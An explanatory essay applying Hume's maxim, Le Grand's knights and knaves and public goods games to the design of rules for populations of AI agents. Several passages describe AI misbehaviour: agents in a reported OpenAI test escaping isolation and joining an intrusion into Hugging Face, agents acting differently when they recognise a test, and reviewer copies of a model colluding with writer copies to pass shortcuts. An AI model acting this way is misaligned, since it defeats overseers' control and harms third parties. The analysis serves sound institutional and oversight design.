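# Knights and Knaves: Designing Institutions for AI Agents of Unknown Motive

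## Rules, motives and populations of AI agents

In writing on government and social policy, a knave is an agent that pursues only its own interest, and a knight is one that acts for others or for the public good, even at some loss to itself. The terms are useful to people who have to write rules for agents whose motives they cannot see, such as a health minister setting doctors' pay or a company that puts several hundred AI programs to work on one piece of software. The company can record everything the programs do, but it still has to guess what they would do under other rules.

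The term "knave" comes from the philosopher David Hume, who held that a constitution should suppose every man a knave. In *Knights, Knaves or Pawns?* (1997), the social policy scholar Julian Le Grand added the knight as a counterpart and argued for policies that suit both. *Should Citizens of a Welfare State Be Transformed into “Queens”?* (2005), a review of a later book by Le Grand, points out that a knave need not break any law. A knavish surgeon may obey every regulation and choose the permitted operations that pay best, while a knightly surgeon chooses the ones patients most need. If the hospital pays best for the operations patients most need, an observer could not tell the two surgeons apart.

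The hospital is an institution, meaning a set of rules, together with whoever enforces them, that turns the actions of many agents into a joint outcome. The same staff may produce a different outcome under different rules. Le Grand writes that in Britain, postwar governments assumed doctors were guided by a professional ethic and left them to judge who needed what. From the late 1980s, reforms made hospitals compete for business from public purchasers. Le Grand attributes the reforms partly to a change in what policy-makers believed about motive, and says that neither the old belief nor the new one rested on evidence.

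*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) applies the idea of an institution to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, over many steps with limited human direction. An agent population is many such agents interacting under common rules, whether they are copies of one model or different models.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes a small population of 16 agents, all running Anthropic's model Claude, that wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run). They worked in a shared code repository, the common store of a program's files, and had few rules. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file into a common folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that managed the repository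 forced the second to choose another. When agents began to break working parts of the compiler as they added new ones, Carlini introduced automatic tests to block such changes. Those tests are a check, a term that covers any monitoring, audit, approval step, penalty or limit on what an agent may do.

Larger groups of agents had a different problem. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, first gave all its agents equal status and let them divide the work through a shared file. The agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and work continued for long periods without progress. Lin calls these agents risk-averse. Knaves leaving the hard work to others would have behaved in much the same way, and so would agents that wanted the project to succeed but had no reason to think a given problem was theirs to solve.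 Cursor then split the agents into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which completed them, and most of the coordination problems went away.

### The public goods game

When an agent does a hard task in a shared repository, everyone gains, but that agent has to do the work. Dawes (1980) gives the general form of this problem in *Social Dilemmas*. In a social dilemma, each individual gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. Dawes's examples include pollution alerts in Eugene, Oregon, when the city asked residents to cycle or walk. One car adds almost nothing to the smog, so each resident does better to drive, but when all of them drive, they all breathe worse air.

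Self-interest does not always harm the group. Dawes describes a common pasture that is overgrazed because each herdsman keeps the profit from an extra animal while everyone shares the damage. He contrasts this with Adam Smith's butcher and baker, who feed their customers by looking after themselves. A rule-maker has little reason to care whether people are knaves if their self-interest serves others in this way.

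Economists study the harder case with the public goods game. In the version that Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used, four players receive 20 tokens each. Each player decides, at the same time as the others, how many tokens to put into a common pot and how many to keep. Every token in the pot then pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who put nothing in. A player's payoff is therefore

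payoff = 20 − (own contribution) + 0.4 × (all contributions together).

A player who puts one token in the pot gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole gets 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. In general, with *n* players who each receive *a* per token, the dilemma exists when *a* is below 1, so the contributor loses, and *n* × *a* is above 1, so the group gains. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* describes the same game in a way that is easier to picture, in which the pot grows by 60% and the four players then split it evenly.

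Here is what one player earns, depending on how many of the other three put in all their tokens while the rest put in none:

| Others who give all 20 | Player gives 20 | Player keeps 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |

A player who keeps the tokens ends with 12 more in every row. If all four players keep them, each ends with 20, when each could have had 32. A lone free-rider, a player who shares in the pot without contributing to it, ends with 44 and leaves the three contributors with 24 each.

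Everybody keeping everything is a Nash equilibrium, because no player can do better by changing only its own choice. If everybody gives everything, any player could raise its payoff from 32 to 44 by withdrawing, so that outcome is not an equilibrium.

Players typically begin by giving about half their tokens and then give less as the rounds pass, according to the summary of earlier experiments in Teo (2026), *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. In Fehr and Gächter's ten-round games without punishment, 53 to 75 percent of players gave nothing in the last round, and the rest gave little. If all the players had been selfish and good at reasoning, they would have given nothing from the first round, which is the equilibrium.

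The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known social dilemma for two players. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the accomplice serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. In every prisoner's dilemma, a player's best outcome is to defect (here, confess) while the other cooperates, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and finally cooperating while the other defects.

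*Action Being Character* explains that the two-player public goods game also has this structure if the pot grows by a factor between 1 and 2. The return of 0.4 is too small here, because each token contributed would yield only 0.8 to the pair, so the players would gain nothing by cooperating. With a return of 0.75, a lone free-rider gets 35, two contributors get 30 each, two free-riders get 20 each, and a lone contributor gets 15.

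### Changing what pays, or relying on what agents care about

Dawes sorts proposals for getting people to cooperate in such situations into two families. One changes the payoffs so that the dilemma disappears. Suppose an inspector fines a player 0.7 tokens for every token kept. Keeping all 20 then gains the player 12 tokens but costs 14 in fines, so even a knave puts everything into the pot. If the inspector checks each player only one round in four, the fine for keeping all 20 must exceed 48 tokens to deter a player who weighs it by the chance of paying it. That is more than the 44 tokens a player can earn at most in a round.

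Repetition can also make cooperation serve a knave's interests, without any inspector. In the early 1950s, the mathematician John Nash commented on an experiment in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in succession. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Nash noted that when a game has no fixed end, two players can be in equilibrium if each cooperates until the other defects and never cooperates again after that. A knave will keep to such an arrangement as long as the future gains from cooperation outweigh the gain from a single defection. The arrangement depends on the players meeting again and on each remembering what the other did.

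The other family leaves the payoffs alone and relies on what the players care about beyond their own payoff. Dawes names altruism, social norms and conscience, and remarks that few of us would take $500 and leave a friend with nothing if both could have $498. In the public goods game, a player who contributes one token loses 0.6 and gives the other three a total of 1.2. If that player values a token in somebody else's hands at more than half a token in its own, contributing is the better choice whatever the others do, so the player faces no dilemma even though the payoffs still describe one.

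Rewards and penalties use up part of what cooperation produces. Dawes gives the example of a collective farm that feeds a police agent, who could have been working in the fields, to stop its workers from selling produce privately. Relying on public spirit instead hurts contributors if the rule-maker has misjudged the players. A single free-rider reduces each contributor's payoff by 8 tokens, and a player who contributes alone ends with 8 instead of 20.

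A rule-maker cannot easily tell knights from knaves by their conduct. Under a large enough fine, both contribute everything. Without a fine, a player who contributes nothing is not necessarily a knave, because people also need some reason to believe that others will not defect before they cooperate themselves, as Dawes concludes from the experiments.

### How AI agents differ from people

Each person in these experiments has one body, one memory and one past, and institutions often rely on this without saying so. A doctor's bad record, for example, still counts against them at the next hospital. Törnberg writes that AI agents "can be copied, replaced or reconfigured", which weakens reputation and makes obligations and sanctions harder to enforce. In Carlini's project, every new session started in a fresh container, a sealed-off working environment, with no memory of earlier sessions, and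 agents updated progress files for whichever agent came next. Fehr and Gächter deliberately created a similar situation by reshuffling 24 players into new groups every round, so that nobody could expect to meet the same partners again.

An agent's behaviour can change even if its underlying model stays the same. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model should behave, allows businesses that build on Claude to give it instructions and a persona, within limits that Anthropic sets. At Cursor, Lin found that the prompts given to the agents affected the system's behaviour more than the choice of model did. A rule-maker who has watched an agent cooperate for a month has therefore learned only how that model behaves under those instructions. For this reason, Törnberg would hold the people or organisations that operate the agents accountable, backed by records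 of what each agent did and which model it ran on.

Many agents may also run on a single model. Carlini's 16 agents did, though Cursor assigned different models to different roles. Anthropic also describes one instance of Claude directing others as subagents, roughly as an employer would. Four people in a public goods game have had different upbringings, so one may be a knave when the others are not, whereas four copies of a model under the same prompt share whatever disposition the model has, apart from the randomness in how it picks words. The copies also share the model's mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

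A large population can also develop its own order. In July 2026 OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity tests on about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over it. By Törnberg's account they shared discoveries, divided up tasks and developed common conventions, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the tests worked. These agents cooperated well with one another, but in the vocabulary of knights and knaves, cooperation within a group is separate from service to the public good.

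An AI agent's dispositions come from text and from training. A language model first learns to predict writing, most of it by people, and developers call the result a base model. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. Teo measured how this further training affects play in the public goods game, using the same setup of four players, 20 tokens and a return of 0.4. The players were agents built on Qwen 2.5, a family of openly available models, in 360 combinations of model size, prompt and other settings. Instruction-trained versions opened with clearly higher contributions than base versions, while model size had no detectable effect on the opening move. Developers can thus shift how cooperative an agent is at the start, an option hospitals don't have with their surgeons.

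It is harder to say whether a high contribution reveals a motive. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Elena Tilli, warns that the classic games probably appear in the models' training text, and that current agents are often too poor at pursuing goals for "cooperation" or "defection" to reflect any strategic intention. Tilli expects today's training for helpful and harmless behaviour to be a poor guide to how agents trained for other purposes will behave. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and a game with four players and 20 tokens each is easy to recognise.

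## Hume's maxim that every official be supposed a knave

A rule-maker who cannot find out the motives of the agents under a set of rules can assume one motive and design the rules for it. Hume defended assuming the worst in *Of the Independency of Parliament*, a 1741 essay about a quarrel in British politics. The Crown had many well-paid offices to give away, and ministers used them to win votes in the House of Commons. The opposition, known as the country party, called this corruption and held that Parliament should not depend on the Crown at all. Eugene Miller, the editor of Hume's *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary*, notes that Hume was criticising the opposition writer Bolingbroke. By implication, Hume was also defending Robert Walpole, the minister who used Crown offices to control the Commons.

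### The maxim and the reasons for it

Hume attributes the maxim to unnamed "political writers". They held that anyone designing a government and its checks should suppose every man a knave who acts only from private interest. The designer should then use that interest to make him serve the public despite his greed and ambition. Otherwise, they said, people have only their rulers' good will to protect their liberty and property, which is no security at all. A kind ruler may do no harm, but his subjects cannot restrain him if he changes, or restrain a worse man who succeeds him.

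The official's self-interest is both the danger and the means of controlling it. He keeps his powers, and the designer sets up incentives so that he benefits most by using them well. The fine on kept tokens in the public goods game works the same way.

Hume calls the maxim just, but admits it is strange that something true in politics should be "false in fact". He thinks most people are not knaves. He has two reasons for designing governments as if they were, and both concern people acting in groups.

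One of Hume's reasons is that honour, which he considers a great check on mankind, loses most of its force when people act for a party. People are more honest in private life than in public life, and they will go further for a party than for themselves. A man who cheats for his own gain faces the contempt of those around him. If he cheats for his party, the people whose opinion he values most approve of him, and he soon learns to ignore his opponents.

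The economist Erik Matson puts this reason at the centre of *Is Every Man a Knave?*, his essay in The Freeman. On his reading, politics brings out the knave in decent people because their companions assure them that they are serving the common good. That fits Hume's words but raises a problem for the maxim. Someone who does more for a party than for himself is not pursuing private interest, so a designer who governs through private interest may have little influence over him. A zealot would turn down a salaried post that might tempt a careerist to desert the party. Hume himself remarks, in another essay excerpted in the National Constitution Center's selection from his *Essays Moral, Political and Literary*, that people are never more obstinate than in a faction formed on a point of principle.

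Hume's other reason is that an assembly decides by majority, so if self-interest moves 51 members out of 100, the whole assembly votes as if it had no public-spirited members. He asserts without argument that self-interest will always move the majority, and his conclusion depends on this claim. Suppose that each member of an assembly of 101 has a 60 percent chance of being a knave, independently of the others. Knaves then hold a majority about 98 percent of the time. If the chance is 40 percent, they hold a majority only about 2 percent of the time, so majority voting protects the public from a large minority of knaves. Since Hume grants that most people are honest in private, he seems to need the effect of party on honour to push the self-interested share above half.

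### The Commons and the Crown

Hume draws from the maxim a test for any government that divides power among several bodies. The examiner identifies each body's separate interest and checks whether the division of power makes that interest coincide with the public's. Hume considers the government good if it does, and expects faction, disorder and tyranny if it does not.

Britain seems to fail this test badly. The king could refuse to approve a law, but Hume regards the royal assent as little more than a form. The Crown's real power lay in running the government, which took a great deal of money that only the Commons could grant. The Commons could therefore strip the Crown of its powers one after another by attaching a condition to every grant and choosing moments when refusing money would embarrass the government without helping a foreign enemy. The House of Lords could not prevent this, because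 it was too weak to stand without the Crown's support. Hume supposes that Cicero or Tacitus would have predicted that the Commons, being able to swallow up the Crown and the Lords, would do so, but it had not.

Hume's explanation is that the Commons as a body would gain by taking over the Crown's powers, but most of its members would lose, because the Crown has so many offices to give out. The members face a social dilemma of their own, since each would get a small share of any power the Commons seized but could have a Crown office to himself. The Crown rewards members who defect from the group, and the public benefits because the group fails to cooperate.

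In Hume's account, the Crown carries the House by granting offices and with the help of what he calls the "honest and disinterested part". Suppose that 30 members in a House of 100 would defend the constitution without any reward. The Crown then has to win over only 21 of the other 70 members, instead of the 51 it would need if nobody were honest, so it has to find fewer offices. Hume's example falls short of a knaves strategy, which is a set of rules meant to work even if every agent is a knave, because he does not say whether the constitution would survive in a House without honest members.

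In a note, Hume also limits his defence to influence that comes from the offices and honours the Crown can grant, and he calls private bribery infamous. He thinks the proper amount of influence is hard to determine, because the Crown's power always rests with one person, king or minister, and power that is too great in an ambitious man's hands may be too small in another's. In his view, republics that spread authority over large assemblies have steadier checks, because one large assembly will have about as much ability and virtue as another.

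### Claims that Hume did not make

The maxim is an assumption to use when designing institutions, so a designer can follow it and still think well of most officials. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay used self-interest in a similar way in *The Federalist*, their essays written to win support for the United States Constitution. According to Law & Liberty's *How “Self-Interest” Works in The Federalist*, they assumed self-interested officials in order to see how badly things would go when the best people were not in charge.

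The maxim is also about people who hold power, such as rulers, courts and senates, and Hume's reasons for it do not carry over easily to everyone who works under rules. A surgeon, for example, usually has no party that would applaud a bad treatment decision or majority that could outvote a good one, so applying the maxim to surgeons takes further argument. Matson describes two arguments that later writers have used for politicians. Friedrich Hayek thought that politics attracts and promotes the unscrupulous, and Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan stressed how much harm a few knaves can do in office.

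Hume wrote about another knave ten years later, in the *Conclusion* to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. This "sensible knave" agrees that society could not survive without respect for property, and that honesty is generally the best policy. He keeps the rules except when he can profit by breaking them without doing society much damage. Hume admits that it would be hard to find an answer that satisfies such a man. He replies that honest people feel an aversion to treachery that no profit can outweigh, and that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation tend to give in to some larger temptation and lose their reputation for good.

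The knave of the political essay need not cheat. The Commons could have ruined the Crown lawfully by refusing to grant money, and a designer can deal with that by changing what the members stand to gain. A sensible knave, by contrast, looks for cases in which the designer's rewards and penalties do not operate, usually because nobody is watching. An AI agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and differently elsewhere, would resemble him. Hume expected the sensible knave to lose his reputation, but that loss would matter less to an agent that its operator can replace.

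### Hamilton and Madison

Hamilton took up the maxim in a 1775 pamphlet, quoting Hume's opening argument at length and using it against Parliament's claim to govern the American colonies. He argued that British voters had some hold over the Commons because members wanted to be re-elected and had to live under the laws they passed. Americans had no such hold, and a member might even please his voters by shifting their taxes onto the colonies. Hamilton still admired Hume at the Constitutional Convention of 1787, where, according to *Hume, Hamilton and Creative Destruction*, he called him "one of the ablest politicians."

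Madison gave the best-known American version of the argument in *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788. He wanted each department of government to have "a will of its own". Its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the others' members, and should not depend on the others for their pay. Each official should have the legal means and a personal motive to resist when another department encroaches, so that, in Madison's phrase, ambition counteracts ambition.

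Hume and Madison both govern officials through interest, but in opposite ways. Hume's Crown restrains the Commons by giving its members a reason to side with the Crown, whereas Madison ties officials' interests to their own department so that they will defend it. Hume defended patronage, which creates the kind of dependence that Madison's rules on pay were meant to prevent. Madison also condemned the British arrangement on moral grounds, for putting private interest in the place of public duty, as Zubia (2026) shows in *Beyond Hume*.

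Zubia argues that scholars overstate how closely Madison followed Hume. In Zubia's view, Madison's first aim was to find rulers with the wisdom and virtue to pursue the common good, and the clash of interests came second. *The Federalist 51* supports this where Madison treats dependence on the people as the main control on government and calls the rest "auxiliary precautions". But he also writes there that rival interests make up for the lack of better motives, which is close to Hume. Neither Madison nor Hamilton expected a constitution to rely on interest alone. In *The Federalist 55*, quoted in Law & Liberty's *The Federalist's Heart of Darkness*, Madison says that republican government presupposes more virtue in people than any other form. In *The Federalist 76*, Hamilton thought it nearly as great a mistake to suppose everyone corrupt as to suppose everyone upright.

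### Interests that a rule can reach

Crown offices could restrain the Commons only if members wanted something the Crown could give or withhold, and if their individual interests differed from the interest of the House. Madison's scheme also needs officials who want something, and departments that lose when another department gains. A rule-maker can govern AI agents as Hume proposed only if the agents want something and have conflicting interests.

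It is not obvious what an institution could offer that an AI agent wants. A member of Parliament who accepted an office drew its salary for years. Carlini's agents remembered nothing between sessions, so a session penalized for an earlier session's conduct would have known of the offence only if someone had written it down. An agent might care about finishing its task, scoring well, getting more computing time or continuing to run. A rule can use any of these as an incentive, as Hume's Crown used offices, provided the agent pursues it steadily enough to change its behaviour when the rule changes. Only experiments can show whether a given agent does.

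Operators can also give an agent an interest. If a prompt tells an agent to earn as many tokens as it can, a fine in tokens should have some influence on it. But that interest lasts only as long as the prompt, which the operator can rewrite. The operator's own interests may be steadier. A company that runs agents wants revenue and wants to avoid lawsuits, and these motives last longer than any session. Törnberg's proposal to hold operators accountable for what their agents do targets the kind of self-interested actor Hume had in mind.

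Some limits work whatever an agent wants, such as the software that kept two of Carlini's agents from claiming the same task. A rule-maker who cannot tell what an agent cares about has to rely more on limits of this kind, or on the agent's good will, which the political writers Hume cites thought gave no security.

### Copies of one model as rival bodies

Suppose a company has one agent write code and a second agent approve it, and both are copies of one model. The agents hold separate offices, but if the model prefers finishing quickly to getting the code right, the writer gains by cutting corners and the reviewer gains by approving the result. The reviewer loses nothing when the writer cuts corners, so it lacks the motive that makes one of Madison's departments resist another.

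Madison's rules on appointment and pay do not solve this. The reviewer may owe the writer nothing and still share all its aims, because the same training produced both. Madison let every department draw its authority from the same source, the people, as long as it came through separate channels. But voters choose among candidates who already differ, whereas a developer who copies a model gives both copies the same disposition.

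Prompts may create some of the difference between two copies of a model that training does not. They strongly affected the agents at Cursor, and an agent told to find faults may look for them as hard as a rival would. The rule-maker would still have to test what happens when those instructions conflict with something both copies were trained to prefer.

Copying also changes how often knaves hold a majority. In an assembly of 101 people, each with an independent 40 percent chance of being a knave, knaves hold a majority about 2 percent of the time. Suppose the members are instead 101 copies of a model that has a 40 percent chance of being a knave, and all the copies share its disposition. Knaves then hold a majority 40 percent of the time, and whenever they do, they hold every seat. If the chance of being a knave is 60 percent, the copies are safer, because knaves hold a majority 60 percent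 of the time, compared with 98 percent among independent people. Copying therefore does the most damage when most individuals would have been honest, which is what Hume believed of people in private life. Real populations probably fall between the two cases, because prompts differ and models pick their words partly at random.

A population of copies is more like Hume's king than his republican assemblies because its character depends on a single disposition. Releasing a new version of the model is like starting a new reign, and checks that suited the old version may be too weak or needlessly strict for the new one. The population may also lack the mixture that saved the constitution in Hume's example, where the Crown could win over some members with offices and rely on others who were honest anyway. If every agent has the same disposition, an incentive that fails with one is likely to fail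 with all of them, and there may be no honest agents to rely on instead.

Hume's point about honour may also apply more strongly to copies of an agent than to people. A member of Parliament sat opposite his opponents and went home to neighbours who might think badly of him. An agent in a large population may read little except messages from other agents. If those agents are copies of it, they will tend to judge a proposed shortcut as it does, and their agreement becomes part of the text on which it bases its next step. This can happen even if the model doesn't enjoy approval as people do. Agents can form such a group against their designers' wishes, as those in OpenAI's July 2026 tests did.

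Copies of a model that refuses the shortcut would discourage one another from taking it just as consistently, so the effect can help as well as harm. A rule-maker who does not know which kind of model is running can add an outsider to the exchange, such as a person or another developer's model, and make that outsider accountable to someone who would lose from the shortcut.

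## Le Grand's case for policies that suit both knights and knaves

Hume expected self-interest to prevail whenever people act in groups. Le Grand made no such prediction in his 1997 article because he found few attempts to test either the old belief about people's motives or the one replacing it.

### From knights and pawns to knaves

Le Grand summarises the post-war welfare state as "financed and operated by knights, for the benefit of pawns". Governments assumed that the people who ran the system and the people who paid for it were knights. They expected doctors, teachers and civil servants to serve the public, and better-off taxpayers to accept rising taxes out of sympathy or civic duty. Le Grand calls the users pawns because planners expected them to take what the system gave them and not to respond to incentives. Patients waited in queues and slept on public wards, and councils chose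 the colour of their tenants' doors.

Le Grand grants some exceptions. Governments had always suspected some benefit claimants of being work-shy and built checks to catch them. Ministers also distrusted doctors as a body, though not as individuals. He quotes Enoch Powell, a former health minister, who complained that the only subject a minister discusses with the medical profession is money. Hume made a similar distinction between an honest man and his party.

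The reforms brought in two kinds of policy for knaves. In a quasi-market, the state still pays for a service but independent providers compete to supply it. A school that parents avoid loses part of its budget, so even a head teacher who cares only about the budget has to please parents. The other kind, which Le Grand calls legal welfare, uses the law to make people do what a knight would do unasked. For example, a minimum wage forces employers to pay more, and the Child Support Agency made absent fathers pay maintenance.

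This loss of faith drew partly on studies which had found that the middle classes got at least as much out of key services as the poor did, and that welfare states in many countries had grown because they served middle-class interests. Those findings are evidence against the idea that taxpayers are knights, but not much evidence about what motivates doctors. The government also showed no wish to find out how its reforms worked. *The Effects of Budgets on Doctors Behaviour* (Dusheiko, Gravelle and colleagues, 2003) reports that when the government created a market inside the National Health Service (NHS) in 1991, it rejected a co-ordinated evaluation and treated asking academics for advice as a sign of weakness.

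In *Knights, Knaves, Pawns, and Queens*, the historian Welshman (2007) disputes Le Grand's account of the post-war years. Drawing on the British debate of the 1970s about "transmitted deprivation", the idea that poverty passes from parents to children, he argues that concern with the behaviour of the poor went far beyond benefit fraud, that "pawns" poorly describes how people saw the poor, and that Le Grand misdates the shift in beliefs. If he is right, beliefs after the war were more mixed than Le Grand's categories suggest, but a government would still have had to design its policies without knowing what motivated people.

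### The hospital with a few idle consultants

A knaves strategy seems to be the cautious choice for such a government. Rules made for knaves should do little harm if people turn out to be knights, whereas rules made for knights could be disastrous if people turn out to be knaves. Le Grand uses an imaginary hospital to illustrate the first claim, which is less obvious.

The hospital pays salaries automatically, and nobody reviews the doctors' work. Most doctors do their best for patients, often making considerable sacrifices. A few consultants (senior specialists) spend their time on the golf course or managing their investments, which threatens the hospital's survival. The hospital then introduces performance-related pay. The idle consultants now earn more by working, so they work. The devoted doctors never worked for the money, so they carry on as before, and the hospital survives.

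All of this depends on the devoted doctors carrying on as before. Le Grand draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit to describe how they might change. A doctor whose pay rises sharply may wonder whether she had been selling herself short, or working too hard, under the old rules. Once she starts thinking about her own advantage, she may keep doing so. The social policy scholar Richard Titmuss had made a similar argument about paying people to give blood.

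A small drop in the devoted doctors' effort could cancel the gain from performance pay. Suppose the hospital has 20 doctors, of whom 17 are devoted and three do nothing, and performance pay gets those three to work. If each of the 17 then does 18 percent less, the hospital loses slightly more than it gained. With ten idle doctors and ten devoted ones, the devoted doctors would have to stop work altogether to cancel the gain. The cautious choice is therefore riskiest where most people were already knights.

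A defender of performance pay could accept that it turns knights into knaves but deny that this matters, because the new knaves would respond to the pay just as the old ones do and patients would get the same treatment. Le Grand finds it distasteful to set up a system that makes people more selfish when society regards altruism as morally better. He also points out that the defence works only if nobody can collect the reward without doing the work.

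The second objection, unlike the first, matters even to a reader who cares only about how patients fare. The devoted doctors used to do many things that no hospital could measure, such as sitting with a frightened patient. If pay changes their motives, they will still do what the hospital measures but may stop doing the rest.

Britain later tried something like the hospital's scheme on general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who refer patients to hospital. The Quality and Outcomes Framework pays GP practices for meeting targets. The Social Market Foundation, a think tank, says that practices met more of the targets than the health department had expected, which cost the Treasury more than it had planned. The King's Fund, which studies health policy, cites evidence that when the scheme rewarded care for diabetics who also had other conditions, their results improved while those of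 other diabetics got worse. Knaves chasing the money would produce this pattern, but so might knights who read the targets as official advice about which patients to put first.

Le Grand also considers keeping the knights strategy and trying to make people more knightly. Amitai Etzioni's communitarian movement wanted to do this by re-educating people in civic virtue. Le Grand finds Etzioni vague about the method, but suggests that law could help. Employers can see from a minimum wage that society disapproves of very low pay, and some of them may come to share the disapproval.

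### Grants for surgeries, fund-holders' surpluses and matched pounds

Le Grand prefers to accept that we do not know what motivates people and to look for policies that produce good results whichever motive they have. He calls these policies robust. (The political theorist Robert Goodin uses the word for institutions that can adapt to new situations, which is a different quality.)

Le Grand's main example is GPs' premises. GPs have been independent contractors since the NHS began, and many own the buildings they work in. The NHS has paid them rent for these buildings since 1966 (Godden 2001). Le Grand describes two schemes for improving the premises. Under the cost rent scheme, a GP who bought new premises received a yearly payment roughly equal to the interest on a mortgage for the full price, regardless of how the GP had paid for them. Improvement grants covered up to two-thirds of the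 cost of building work, and only GPs who owned their premises could apply.

For a £30,000 extension, the grant pays £20,000 and the GP pays £10,000. If the extension adds £15,000 to the value of the building, a knave makes £5,000 by having it built. A knight has it built to give patients better rooms, which they get in either case.

Le Grand says the schemes were very successful, citing a 1992 survey by the bank Hambros. Spending through the two schemes came to £6,500 a year for each GP, compared with £620 for maintaining and refurbishing GPs' suites in health centres.

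These figures are not directly comparable. The £620 paid for the upkeep of existing rooms, while the £6,500 included the cost of financing whole buildings, which would be much higher whatever anyone's motives were. Ownership also differed. According to Godden, people had come to identify health centres with ownership and control by the local health authority. The £620 may therefore reflect the authorities' budgets, and GPs who did not own their rooms could not have applied for an improvement grant however much they cared about their patients.

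Even a fair comparison of spending would not show that the schemes suited both kinds of GP. If all GPs were knaves, they would still have spent freely when someone else paid two-thirds of the cost and they kept the building. Le Grand would need evidence that GPs with different motives used the schemes and that patients gained in each case. The basic arrangement has at least lasted. The Institute for Government (2024) found that GP partners are still typically responsible for their premises and that the NHS still reimburses their rent or mortgage costs.

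There is better evidence on fund-holding, his second example. From 1991, larger practices could choose to hold a budget for some of their patients' non-emergency hospital treatment, and could keep any surplus if they spent it on something that benefited patients. This condition seems to have been loose. A practice might improve its premises or hire staff, and Le Grand notes that extra staff would let GPs provide a better service "or perhaps a more relaxed one". Dusheiko and colleagues explain that partners could not pay the surplus to themselves, but could spend it on a building they owned and profit when they sold it.

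In its early years, the scheme also let a practice get a bigger budget by sending more patients to hospital in the year before it joined, because health authorities based the budget on that year's admissions. Croxson, Propper and Perkins (2001), in *Do doctors respond to financial incentives?*, followed practices in North West Anglia over four years. Non-emergency admissions rose by about 10 percent in the year before a practice joined and fell by a similar amount the year after. The NHS budget was fixed, so the extra money came out of the share of practices that had stayed outside the scheme.

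The GPs who inflated their budgets were not necessarily knaves. A doctor who wanted more money to spend on her own patients had as much reason to do it as one who wanted a more valuable building, but she would still have left less for the patients of other practices. Calling her a knight doesn't specify whom she serves, and when a scheme divides a fixed sum among practices, the interests of different groups of patients can conflict even if nobody is selfish.

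After the government abolished fund-holding in 1999, Dusheiko and colleagues measured the effect of the budgets by comparing more than 7,000 practices over the two years before and the two years after. Fund-holding had reduced non-emergency admissions by 3.3 percent and had no effect on emergency admissions. The reduction accounted for 57 percent of the gap between fund-holders and other practices, and the rest came from differences between the practices that had volunteered and those that had not.

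The budgets clearly changed what GPs did, but the study was not designed to show why. In its model, GPs weigh the benefit to patients against the practice's income, and the model does not distinguish between income they spend on themselves and income they spend on further services. Knights who wanted to fund more services and knaves who wanted the money for themselves would therefore both have referred fewer patients. Whether the reduction was good for patients depends on which patients missed out, and admission rates alone do not show that.

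Le Grand's other two examples were proposals. In Britain then, people who needed long-term care had to run down their savings before the state would help, which gave them a reason to hide the money or give it away. Le Grand proposed that the state give everyone who needed care a basic minimum and match every pound that they or their relatives added, up to a limit. A daughter who paid £50 a week towards her mother's care would buy £100 worth, and people planning for their own old age would get extra care at half price. Nobody would have a reason to hide savings, because the state would not ask about them. A mother whose children gave nothing would still receive the minimum.

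Le Grand admitted that the scheme would give more to those who could contribute more, so it would probably be less progressive than a means test. He thought it would work better for pensions. The government already subsidised private pensions through tax reliefs, which cost about half as much as the state pension and favoured people on higher tax rates. Spending the same money on matching grants would also help people who paid no tax.

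### Pawns and queens

In the 1997 article, pawns are a third kind of person alongside knights and knaves. In *Motivation, agency and public policy*, Le Grand (2003) treats whether someone is a pawn as a separate question from whether they are a knight or a knave. *Should Citizens of a Welfare State Be Transformed into “Queens”?*, a critical notice in *Economics and Philosophy*, presents these as two axes. People are knights or knaves according to what they want, and pawns or queens according to whether they can make responsible choices. A patient could therefore be a selfish pawn or a public-spirited queen.

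According to the notice, Le Grand also understands self-interest broadly, as whatever people care about. Taken literally, this would make a devoted doctor a knave, because she cares about her patients. Knights and knaves differ in what they do when helping requires them to give something up, and a well-designed robust policy removes those occasions.

The second axis adds a check on providers that needs no inspector. If patients or parents can go elsewhere and the money goes with them, a bad provider loses income. Le Grand (2011), in *Quasi-Market versus State Provision of Public Services*, contrasts this with a state monopoly, in which a school can ignore unhappy parents because its funding arrives regardless. He says that for choice to work, users must have good information and somewhere else to go, and providers must not be able to pick the easiest customers. Providers must also want to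 keep their business. A knave will want to, but a knight who is sure she knows best might watch patients leave without changing anything. Le Grand also does not want users to be queens with unlimited choice over services and public money.

In a later article, *Knights and knaves return*, Le Grand (2010) sorts ways of running public services into trust, mistrust, voice and choice, each with its own assumptions about motive. By then he had worked as a senior policy adviser to Prime Minister Tony Blair.

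Reviewers paid more attention to the new axis than to the one between knights and knaves. The economist Andrew Leigh (2004) found the older question less interesting and its answer sensible. He directed his criticism at the "demogrant", £10,000 that Le Grand wanted every citizen to receive at 18 and use only for education, a home, a business or a pension. Le Grand admitted that there was no easy way to stop recipients turning it into cash. Leigh expected the money to make young adults work less and to push up house prices.

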